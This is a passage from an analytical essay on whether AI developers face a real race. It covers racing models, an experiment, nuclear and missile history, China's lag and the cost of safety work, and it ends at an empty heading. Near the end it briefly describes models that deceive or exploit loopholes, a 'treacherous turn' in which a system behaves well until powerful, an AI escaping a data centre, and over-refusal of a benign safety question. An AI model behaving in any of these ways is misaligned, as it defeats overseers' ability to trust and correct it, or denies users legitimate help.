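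This result differs from the 2013 one because the two models give competitors different information at different times. In the 2013 model, teams learn how strong their rivals are just before making a single decision. In the 2026 model, firms learn what their rivals are doing while they can still respond, so the threat of a renewed race can deter both from starting one. The 2026 model describes today's companies better because they train one model after another. The 2013 result could still apply to a last decision before one developer pulls permanently ahead.

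Openness has a drawback even when firms can respond to each other. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that cannot restart once they stop, where the danger comes from developing AI rather than running it. If a firm would quickly learn that its rival had stopped, it is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and only even faster detection restores it. Fudenberg and Koh call the 2013 model static because it ignores such timing problems.

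Trust here means each firm's confidence that its rival is rational and not a fanatic that will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium in the model ends in disaster, even if both firms are in fact rational and would have stopped together. The race argument assumes that nothing can slow both sides, and in this model a firm helps make that true by strongly expecting its rival never to stop. Fudenberg and Koh write about firms but suggest the model may also apply to states.

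### How large is the incentive to race?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to quantify the incentive by modeling three laboratories during a *takeoff period*. This period begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. An accident at any laboratory destroys the value of all three, contrary to the 2013 assumption that losing teams are harmless.

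A laboratory's *hurdle* is the reduction in danger it would demand in return for one more month of delay. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. If one decision-maker set the same pace for all three laboratories, the hurdle would be only 0.25 percentage points, which reflects a preference for earlier rewards. A laboratory that decides alone has a hurdle of about 8.3 points, made up of three parts:

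- 0.25 points for the same preference for earlier rewards;
- 0.50 points because each laboratory counts only its own third of the danger that its speed adds;
- 7.5 points for the contest, in which arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize.

This can happen even if the contest isn't winner-take-all. In Gan's version, a laboratory one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with a one-in-three chance if all three are tied.

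The effect on speed and danger is very large:

| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

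Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk between racing and the common rule, or 91 per cent of the gap. That share depends on the order of the calculation. If each laboratory first has to count all the danger its own research adds, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 per cent of the 69-point gap. The average over both orders is 65 per cent.

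These figures describe a scenario and are not measurements. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then made the contest just strong enough for racing laboratories to spend half their computing power on research, so the contest is large partly because of that choice. When Gan lowered the risk at full speed to 25 per cent, the common rule reduced it to about 4 per cent, and the contest's average share of the gap fell to 44 per cent. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed race. Surveyed AI researchers typically put the risk of catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent, though they weren't asked to assume a full-speed takeoff.

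Delay reduces risk in the model only because safety research continues in the meantime. If the laboratories learned nothing from that research, slower development would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the laboratories down. A defender of the race argument who doubts that safety theory is making progress could use this point, but it supports getting through the takeoff quickly whether or not there is a rival.

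Gan also estimated that if one laboratory alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves, but it is still substantial, and it is evidence against the claim that restraint by one developer changes nothing.

More safety research also lowers the risk, but competition cancels part of the benefit. If every laboratory raises safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, they respond to the competition by raising capability research to 75 per cent. The risk falls to about 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the same safety effort under a common rule. Gan applies this to the White House Accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits but accepted no limit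 on speed. In the model, the accord can make the race less dangerous without slowing it. Gan did not estimate how well the audits would work.

The 2013 model has no equivalent of the 0.50 points for uncounted danger. Its teams choose complete safety when there is no enmity between them. In Gan's model, even if arriving first earned the laboratories nothing, they would still run twice the risk they would run under the common rule, because each would ignore the harm it might do to the others.

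The models' predictions differ even more when rivals are equal. In the 2013 model, if every team knows that the top two are exactly level, the leader has no margin and takes no precautions, since a team can still win by cutting safety. Laboratories that published every advance at once would also always be level, but Gan finds that they would slow to the pace of the common rule because none of them could get ahead. Gan cautions that real releases come late, leave out some private research and reach foreign rivals.

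### Does the number of developers matter?

In the 2013 model, extra teams usually make an accident more likely, and Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging groups to merge. But extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is about 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

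The 2026 models mostly support the general rule that rivalry lowers safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between safety and speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first. They find that when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

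They also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that dropped out would still be exposed to a rival's AGI. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make it more or less dangerous depending on which side of the critical size the market is on. Mergers, limits on resources and a cautious public competitor can help in some circumstances, so reducing the number of private firms is not always the remedy.

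In Gan's model, the risk is 53 per cent with two racing laboratories, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at any given pace is the same however many laboratories are racing. If each additional laboratory instead adds its own danger, laboratories may each slow down a little as others join, but the total risk still rises in all of Gan's cases.

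### An experiment with paid players

All these results assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they play such a race for money. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, 44 per cent of whom were South African.

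Each player played a company racing one competitor. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds.

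The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it. Only a winner could then suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect slightly more, about 61 points each, in the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent. They could expect far less in the other groups, about 27 points each when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and 7 when it was 90 per cent.

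Players chose Unsafe in 64 per cent of decisions in the 10 per cent risk group and in about 56 per cent in each of the others. People did not behave more safely at 90 than at 60 per cent risk, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted they would in a plan registered before they collected the data. A player's taste for gambling, measured separately, did not predict Unsafe choices either. The level of risk may not be the only reason the 10 per cent group chose Unsafe more often, because the researchers added that group later and it included a much larger proportion of South Africans than the 60 per cent group.

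The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time when tied would choose it about 43 per cent of the time when one step ahead and about 57 per cent when one step behind. To gain one step on a rival, a player has to choose Unsafe for two rounds while the rival chooses Safe.

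That effect is small and fragile, so "drives" is too strong a word for it. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left out each player's first-round choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

Players responded more clearly to their competitors' choices. In the same analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe had more than 80 per cent higher odds of switching to Unsafe if the competitor had just chosen Unsafe. Even this link may not be causal, because both players' choices depend on everything that happened earlier in the race, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge. Their simulation, in which successful strategies spread by imitation, reproduced the differences between the groups. But it fitted best when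 success had very little influence on which strategies spread, so it adds little support for their explanation.

The 2013 model also predicts that weak teams take the greatest risks, at least when each team knows only its own capability. But the players in the experiment could see both positions. Their game also lacked the central danger of an AI race, which is that a reckless winner can harm others. A setback hurt only the winner, so a player who fell behind risked nothing by losing. The experiment had no group without a competitor, so it cannot show how much of the Unsafe behaviour came from rivalry and how much from the higher pay.

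The players made each decision within two minutes for a few pounds, whereas a laboratory answers to investors, employees and regulators, and a government may take years to decide. The result most likely to carry over is that players tended to match a competitor's recklessness, since the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back only when they expect their rivals to respond. Records of what companies and states did when they believed a rival was ahead would be much better evidence than this experiment for the claim that developers cut safety because they are behind.

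## Is the rival as close as claimed?

The United States has twice rushed to build a weapon because its experts wrongly believed that a dictatorship was about to build it first. The weapon was the atomic bomb in the 1940s, when the feared rival was Nazi Germany, and the long-range missile in the late 1950s, when the rival was the Soviet Union. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that compares the two episodes, warns that people who worry about AI could make the same mistake about China.

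### The German bomb

The fear was reasonable at first. German chemists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei, in December 1938, and the German army took charge of nuclear research the following year. As late as 1942, the American and German programmes were at about the same stage. But that year the German army concluded that fission would not help decide the war. *Are you really in a race?* dates Hitler's decision against a crash programme to June 1942. His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, and he needed the labour and raw materials elsewhere. German physicists kept working on reactors, but only on a small scale.

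American fear peaked in the same months. In June 1942 Compton warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American ones were due. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that its scientists knew as much as his own. The warning also helped his case for speeding up the American project. German physicists were worried about an American bomb too. Plokhy writes in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* that nobody in Germany became more concerned about it than Werner Heisenberg, the leading figure in the German project.

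The Allies learned gradually that Germany was not close to building a bomb. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no progress towards one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that the Allies could not rely on this while any real doubt remained. By June 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was describing the race with Germany to congressmen in the past tense. In November, scientists who had followed the advancing armies and searched German laboratories reported that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. The capture of the remaining sites and physicists in spring 1945 ended the doubt.

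By then the project had other purposes. Its leaders planned to use the bomb against Japan, and they wanted to know whether it worked before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes the pressure this put on the schedule of the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos after it became clear that there was no German bomb to beat. The project continued even though the fear of a rival that started it had ended. Anyone who uses a rival to justify haste should therefore state in advance what evidence would make the haste unnecessary.

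### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, when fear of Germany was greatest, the physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, as the philosopher Toby Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). The explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth, and nitrogen nuclei in the air might fuse. This could release enough energy to make the surrounding air fuse too, and so on until the whole atmosphere had burned.

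Such a fire can spread only if fusion heats each new region of air faster than the region cools. Very hot air cools quickly because its electrons give off radiation, which escapes. The physicists compared the two rates. In the written version that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946, a year after the test, heat losses always exceeded gains, even though the three had deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts. They left open a distant possibility that the fire could spread in some more complicated way, and *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* notes that they called for further work.

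Accounts differ on how sure the scientists were before the test. Compton reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives his figure as one in three million, which is about nine times smaller. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, rejected both figures. He wrote in a letter, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". According to Nautilus, he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's first calculation and had never believed its result. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* also expresses doubt that any meaningful calculation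 could have produced Compton's number.

Bethe was right about the physics, but anyone deciding whether to go ahead also had to allow for a mistake in the calculation. Los Alamos scientists made a serious one in 1954, when they predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would release the energy of 5 million tonnes of TNT. It released about three times that, because a form of lithium they had treated as inert took part in the reaction. Ord points out that they had spent longer on that calculation than on the 1942 one and knew more about fusion by then. Suppose there was a 1 per cent chance that the 1942 reasoning contained a major error, and a one in a thousand chance of ignition if it did. The total risk would be ten in a million, more than three times Compton's limit.

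The Manhattan Project is therefore a mixed example of safety theory under wartime pressure. The safety work began three years before the test and occupied a handful of theorists, and there is no sign that it delayed the bomb. However, secrecy prevented outside review, and the people who checked the danger wanted the weapon to work. Ord suggests that the project could have appointed a second team to analyse the problem independently, and another to argue against going ahead. Both would have required few resources. AI developers are in a harder position because they have no theory that would let them compare two rates.

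If a nuclear test could really have ignited the atmosphere, beating Germany to the bomb would have protected nobody, since a German test could have done the same. The best protection would have been to warn the Germans, who had already considered a similar danger. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Heisenberg would not say for certain that a chain reaction could be controlled, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea of turning the Earth into a star. *Are you really in a race?* lists this concern among the reasons Germany gave up on the bomb, but the shortage of time and materials would probably have been enough on its own.

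### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A CIA history (1975) traces the "missile gap" controversy to the intelligence estimate that followed, according to which the Soviet missile programme might already be a crash programme.

That December, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 they forecast 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961 they put the number at 10 to 25, and the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) says that even this was somewhat high. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the research organisation RAND, later wrote that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had about forty.

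The analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests but very little about production. According to the CIA, they would have preferred to give no numbers, but they did so because they thought the threat was too important to leave out and US defence planners needed figures. They also reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of deployed missiles did not mean there were none. Groves had reasoned the same way about Germany. This caution is sensible early in a search, but it is a mistake if no amount of searching can change the conclusion.

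Better information ended the dispute. Day's *Of myths and missiles* reports that the first successful CORONA spy satellite mission, in August 1960, reduced the uncertainty and that a mission in late 1961 provided definitive proof. A *National Intelligence Estimate* in the US State Department's archive shows that analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be when they concluded that many suspected sites held none. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (September 1961), they wrote that they were on firmer ground than ever before, although significant gaps remained.

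Several parties gained from the error. The US Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, often gave higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers than the CIA's director, while the Army often gave lower ones. John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap against the governing party in his 1960 presidential campaign. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, gained prestige by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages", but the boast later helped to justify a much larger American force. None of this proves that anyone lied about the estimates, since the Air Force could have sincerely believed the numbers that suited it.

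The count of four missiles also undermined what Ellsberg had believed about Soviet aims. He and his colleagues had assumed that a rival able to build a decisive weapon was racing to build it. The Soviet Union could have built many more missiles in the three years after its first test, when a surprise attack might have succeeded, but had chosen not to.

### How far behind is China?

China is the most prominent rival in today's argument, and estimates of how far it is from the US frontier vary widely. Inc. Russia reported the first figure below, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figure, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported the others in November 2026.

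| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, across a range of abilities | About 8 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | The best Chinese and US scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks | 3 per cent |
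| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | The Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | The best Chinese and US models on a combined index | 47 against 65 points |

China may be further behind the US than Bloomberg Intelligence's series suggests. The series put the gap at 15 per cent early in 2026 and 9 per cent in May, and the latest scores, 81.1 for the Chinese model and 83.4 for the US model, put it at about 3 per cent. But a percentage difference between two high scores is a poor guide to how long China would need to catch up. Measured by how far each model falls short of a perfect score, the Chinese shortfall is 14 per cent larger, at 18.9 points against 16.6. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model is 28 per cent behind. That comparison uses newer models and a revised method, so it doesn't mean that the gap widened ninefold in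 two months.

Estimates in months are more useful for the race argument, but they describe past progress. A seven-month gap means the best US models reached the same level about seven months earlier. China might need much longer than that to reach today's US level, or less time if its progress speeds up. Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could grow to nine months, because the US government has tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and because US companies have made distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) harder. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

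If they do depend on it, the current gap is poor evidence of what would happen if the United States slowed down. A developer that learns from its rival's models can follow closely and still be unable to overtake, because it would run out of better models to copy. The figures also cover only models that outsiders can test, and companies in both countries may have stronger ones they haven't released.

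Together, the estimates in months put China roughly three to eight months behind. It is a serious competitor, much closer than Germany was to a bomb in 1944. But it is behind on every measure in the table, so anyone who claims China is ahead needs some other kind of evidence.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian examines some of that other evidence. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its AI developers are short of advanced chips and memory, which extra power can't replace. It has many scientists, but 87 of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019 were still at US institutions in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. China's supposed advantage in data also matters less than it seems, because laboratories in both countries start from much the same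 internet text and increasingly make their gains in later training stages that need specialised data.

Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that in practice the answer is always "larger". Someone who always wants a larger lead would oppose slowing down whether the lead was three months or three years, so their argument doesn't depend on how close the rival is.

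### What is China trying to build?

A country can be close behind in AI without racing for the same thing. Some Chinese companies do say they are pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. The Chinese government has talked more about putting AI to use. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aimed for AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

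The market also pushes companies towards cheap products. The Business Times describes a price war among more than 1,100 Chinese language models and a forecast that the industry may not make a profit until 2030. This makes it harder for companies to pay for an expensive attempt at superintelligence, though a government could pay for one.

These two sets of evidence are compatible, because companies can pursue AGI with the chips they have while the state concentrates on factories, hospitals and offices. Ambitious companies alone are not enough to support the race argument, which is that a hostile power will win unless its rivals cut safety work. So far the evidence that the Chinese state has organised a crash programme is weak. Qian warns that observers often mistake an ambition stated in a government document for an achievement, and a founder's talk of superintelligence is no better evidence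 of what his company can do.

Still, a government can change course quickly. According to Ord's figures, the United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the atomic bomb in the last three years of its wartime programme as in the three years before. An observer in 1941 would have seen a slow committee with little money. China's current priorities are therefore good evidence about this year, but much weaker evidence about 2029.

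Chinese safety work also matters here because some versions of the race argument assume that the rival will do none. In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework that sets limits for dangerous AI abilities, including deception. That September, a revised government framework listed loss of human control among AI's risks. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported a year later that both China and the United States were voicing concern about the technology.

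This is enough to reject the claim that China ignores the problem, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies are careful. A company can have a safety framework and still train its next model without following it. Outsiders can measure a model's abilities by running it, but they need access to the company to learn how much safety work went into it. They therefore know less about Chinese precautions than about Chinese capabilities, so people can assume either that a rival is reckless or that it is responsible.

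### Why the premise is hard to check

The Soviet Union hid its missile sites, but they were large, and satellites eventually photographed the places where they would have been. Satellites can also photograph the data centres an AI project needs, but the pictures don't show what the computers inside are training.

Many people who describe the gap have an interest in how large it seems. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, repeated Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 per cent figure within days of its publication. US companies that oppose regulation benefit if China seems close, and so do officials who want bigger budgets. A company that wants stricter chip controls can use either answer, since a narrow gap makes the controls urgent and a wide one suggests that they work. It therefore helps to ask what each figure measures and whether someone with the opposite interest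 accepts it.

Believing in a race can also help create one. *Are you really in a race?* gives the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1969 President Nixon announced the end of the US programme, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. Soviet leaders assumed the Americans would cheat and built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly in response to a US programme that no longer existed. Chinese officials who read that the United States must win no matter what could reach a similar conclusion about AI.

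A developer can't be certain whether its rival is close, so it has to decide based on a probability. Suppose that skipping safety work adds 10 percentage points to the risk of an accident. If the rival is close, haste also cuts the rival's chance of winning by 30 points, and if it isn't, haste achieves nothing. If a rival's victory is as bad as an accident, haste is worthwhile only when the chance that the rival is close exceeds one in three. If it is half as bad, the chance has to exceed two in three. Groves acted as though any remaining chance that the rival was close justified haste. That standard makes sense if haste has no downside, but skipping safety work raises the risk of an accident.

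### When the rival is closer than expected

Underestimating a rival can also do harm. The United States expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. Any American policy that relied on a long monopoly had less than half the time planned. There was little to see in advance, because the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943, according to Ord. DeepSeek similarly surprised Americans in early 2025, and Qian thinks many are still reacting to the shock.

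The Manhattan Project is the best case for taking an uncertain rival seriously. Compton could not have known in June 1942 that Germany was giving up, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe. Starting the project was reasonable on the evidence he had, even though the fear behind it turned out to be wrong.

The Soviet bomb is a weaker argument for haste because the Soviet Union caught up partly by taking what the Americans had learned. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on detailed knowledge of the plutonium bomb. Captured German uranium also brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year. Ord concludes that the atomic scientists' own work did a lot to speed up their rival. If the Americans had correctly forecast the Soviet bomb in 1945, they would have had reason to guard the laboratory better and try harder for an agreement while their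 monopoly lasted. A US company that expects China to copy or steal its models has a similar reason to spend more on security, which is a form of safety work.

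## Does safety work lose the race?

Even against a close rival, skipping safety work helps only if that work would have taken long enough to change who finishes first. The safety cost has four parts:

- *Research effort* is the staff, money and computing power that a developer puts into safety.
- *Delayed training* is time during which a developer holds off building a more capable model.
- *Delayed release* is time between finishing a model and letting customers or soldiers use it.
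- *Reduced performance* is any ability that a model loses when its developer makes it safer.

Delaying training postpones the day a developer reaches a given capability. Safety research does so only if it takes people or chips away from capability research. Delaying a release changes who can use a capability first, but the developer can keep working in the meantime.

### What safety costs

The lowest cost estimates are for rules that legislators have already proposed. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* considers bills in California and New York that would require the largest developers to publish safety policies and test their models for dangerous abilities. It allows $25 million for testing and guesses that training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add 0.1 per cent to the cost. People at AI laboratories told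 the author that complexity, staff and delay would bring the figure closer to 1 per cent. Outside audits and location checks on chips might add another 1 per cent.

A 2 per cent rise in training costs would reduce a tenfold US advantage in computing power to 9.8 times. The author estimates that the tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, so at that rate the rules would take three to six days off the US lead. These are rough guesses, and the author also considers ten rules that each add 10 per cent to training costs. Together they would double the cost of training and take about four to seven months off the lead, which is roughly all of the current US lead.

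The bills mostly require testing and disclosure, but solving alignment could take far more work. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a legal minimum of 25 per cent for published safety research.

A developer can devote a large share of its computing power to safety research without slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that a laboratory starts with 50 per cent of its computing power in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. If the extra computing power for safety comes from the customers' share, every new capability still arrives on schedule. In this scenario, customers lose 11.5 per cent of their services during the takeoff period,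 and the chance of an accident falls from 75 to 51 per cent.

Moving 20 percentage points from capability research to safety instead would slow progress to about 77 per cent of its former speed, given the same chips and models. However, Gan takes the growth of computing power as given, so the model doesn't account for a company buying fewer chips after losing revenue. Companies may also have less computing power to take from customers than Gan assumes. One leading laboratory's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power was for uses other than serving paying customers.

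For delayed training, there appears to be no public measurement of how many months alignment work has added to any leading model.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that China's mandatory security assessment delayed the release of Baidu's chatbot ERNIE by roughly six months. Most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. The rules behind these delays include content reviews, so the delays are weak evidence of how long alignment takes.

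Delaying a release might not shrink the US lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow US work. If US companies kept new models private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, though American customers and soldiers would also have to wait for those models.

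Researchers call the performance a model loses through safety training the *alignment tax* or *safety tax*. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes one study in which training on human preferences weakened translation and reading comprehension, and another in which greater safety came with larger losses of general ability.

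These losses depend on the method. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence doesn't justify assuming a loss is unavoidable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic data to a model's ordinary training material improved its alignment and had only a marginal effect on its general ability.

General tests can also understate how much ability a model loses to safety work because, as *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) points out, their harmless questions rarely trigger a model's safeguards. These tests would miss a model that refuses to tell a chemistry teacher which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes measuring the lost ability as an equivalent amount of training compute, with the level of safety held fixed. That would make it easier to compare the loss with a lead over a rival, but no general figure exists yet.

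### *Mutually Assured Deregulation*

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines the belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He argues that it depends on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules cause serious delay, and that being first makes a country safer overall.

Abiri argues against a lasting lead by citing a public ranking on which the best US model's margin over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted almost twelve times as much private investment in 2024. He attributes the narrowing to falling costs, openly published models, security breaches and researchers who change jobs.

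This is good evidence that followers can stay close. It doesn't show that a short lead is worthless, and percentage gaps are a poor measure of how far behind followers are in time. Abiri himself accepts that the trade might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, as Aschenbrenner expects.

Most of the evidence that rules need not cause delay comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator cut the time to authorisation by 40 per cent with a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision. The median US review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. IBM reports that data standards cut its time to clear outside data for AI use by 58 per cent.

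The finance and drug figures compare slower and faster oversight. They show that good administration saves time, but a drug company with no review at all would still reach the market sooner. Abiri also gives an opposing example, the Dodd-Frank banking law, which raised US banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. None of these figures measures the cost of alignment work.

On the third assumption, Abiri argues that rushing AI development gives rivals dangerous tools and weakens protection against cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model (the numbers that store what it learned in training) leaked in March 2023. Such leaks are a reason to slow development only if doing so leaves less to steal.

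He also answers the argument that safety researchers need the most advanced models. He writes that researchers already have full access to models that deceive people or exploit loopholes in their instructions, and still struggle to fix them. That shows access isn't enough, though researchers might do even worse without it. His better example is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had paused some genetic engineering experiments agreed on containment rules for resuming the work.

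A defender of racing could accept nearly all of this and still reply that inexpensive rules don't guarantee adequate safety. Abiri's evidence on cost concerns paperwork, licensing and supervised trials, but the danger he describes is an AGI that nobody can recall. Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead. If he is right, a country that did adequate safety work alone could lose the race. He concludes that international coordination is probably necessary.

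### When safety work helps a developer win

Work that makes AI systems follow instructions reliably can speed up their adoption, even if it slows down training. If a drone attacks the wrong vehicle once in every twenty flights, commanders will either ground it or assign people to check every target. Companies have the same problem with an AI agent that sometimes deletes their files.

Techniques developed for alignment have also made models more useful. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an early version in 2017 to teach goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The same kind of training can lower scores on some tests,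 a loss known as an alignment tax, but the model can still be a better product.

Security measures can protect a lead too. An Astral Codex Ten essay points out that a data centre that is hard for an AI to break out of is also harder for a spy to break into, and that tracking chips for safety would make them harder to smuggle. The essay compares the 1 to 2 per cent cost of safety rules with the effect of selling advanced chips to China. It cites a projection that such sales could cut the US advantage in newly added computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold. Anyone concerned mainly with the race should therefore worry much more about chip sales than about safety tests.

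These benefits are strongest for faults that a buyer can see. An army can run a targeting system on thousands of recorded scenes and count the mistakes. But such tests can't rule out what *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well only until it is powerful.

A buyer comparing an aligned system with one that behaves well only until it can act against people might see identical results and choose the cheaper one. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* similarly points out that undetected failures don't reduce a model's capability but leave it less aligned than it looks. *Alignment Pretraining* observes that developers are more likely to adopt methods that are simple and don't weaken the model. Competition can therefore lead developers to fund a lot of safety work without funding the safety theory that would rule out a treacherous turn.

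### Spending a lead

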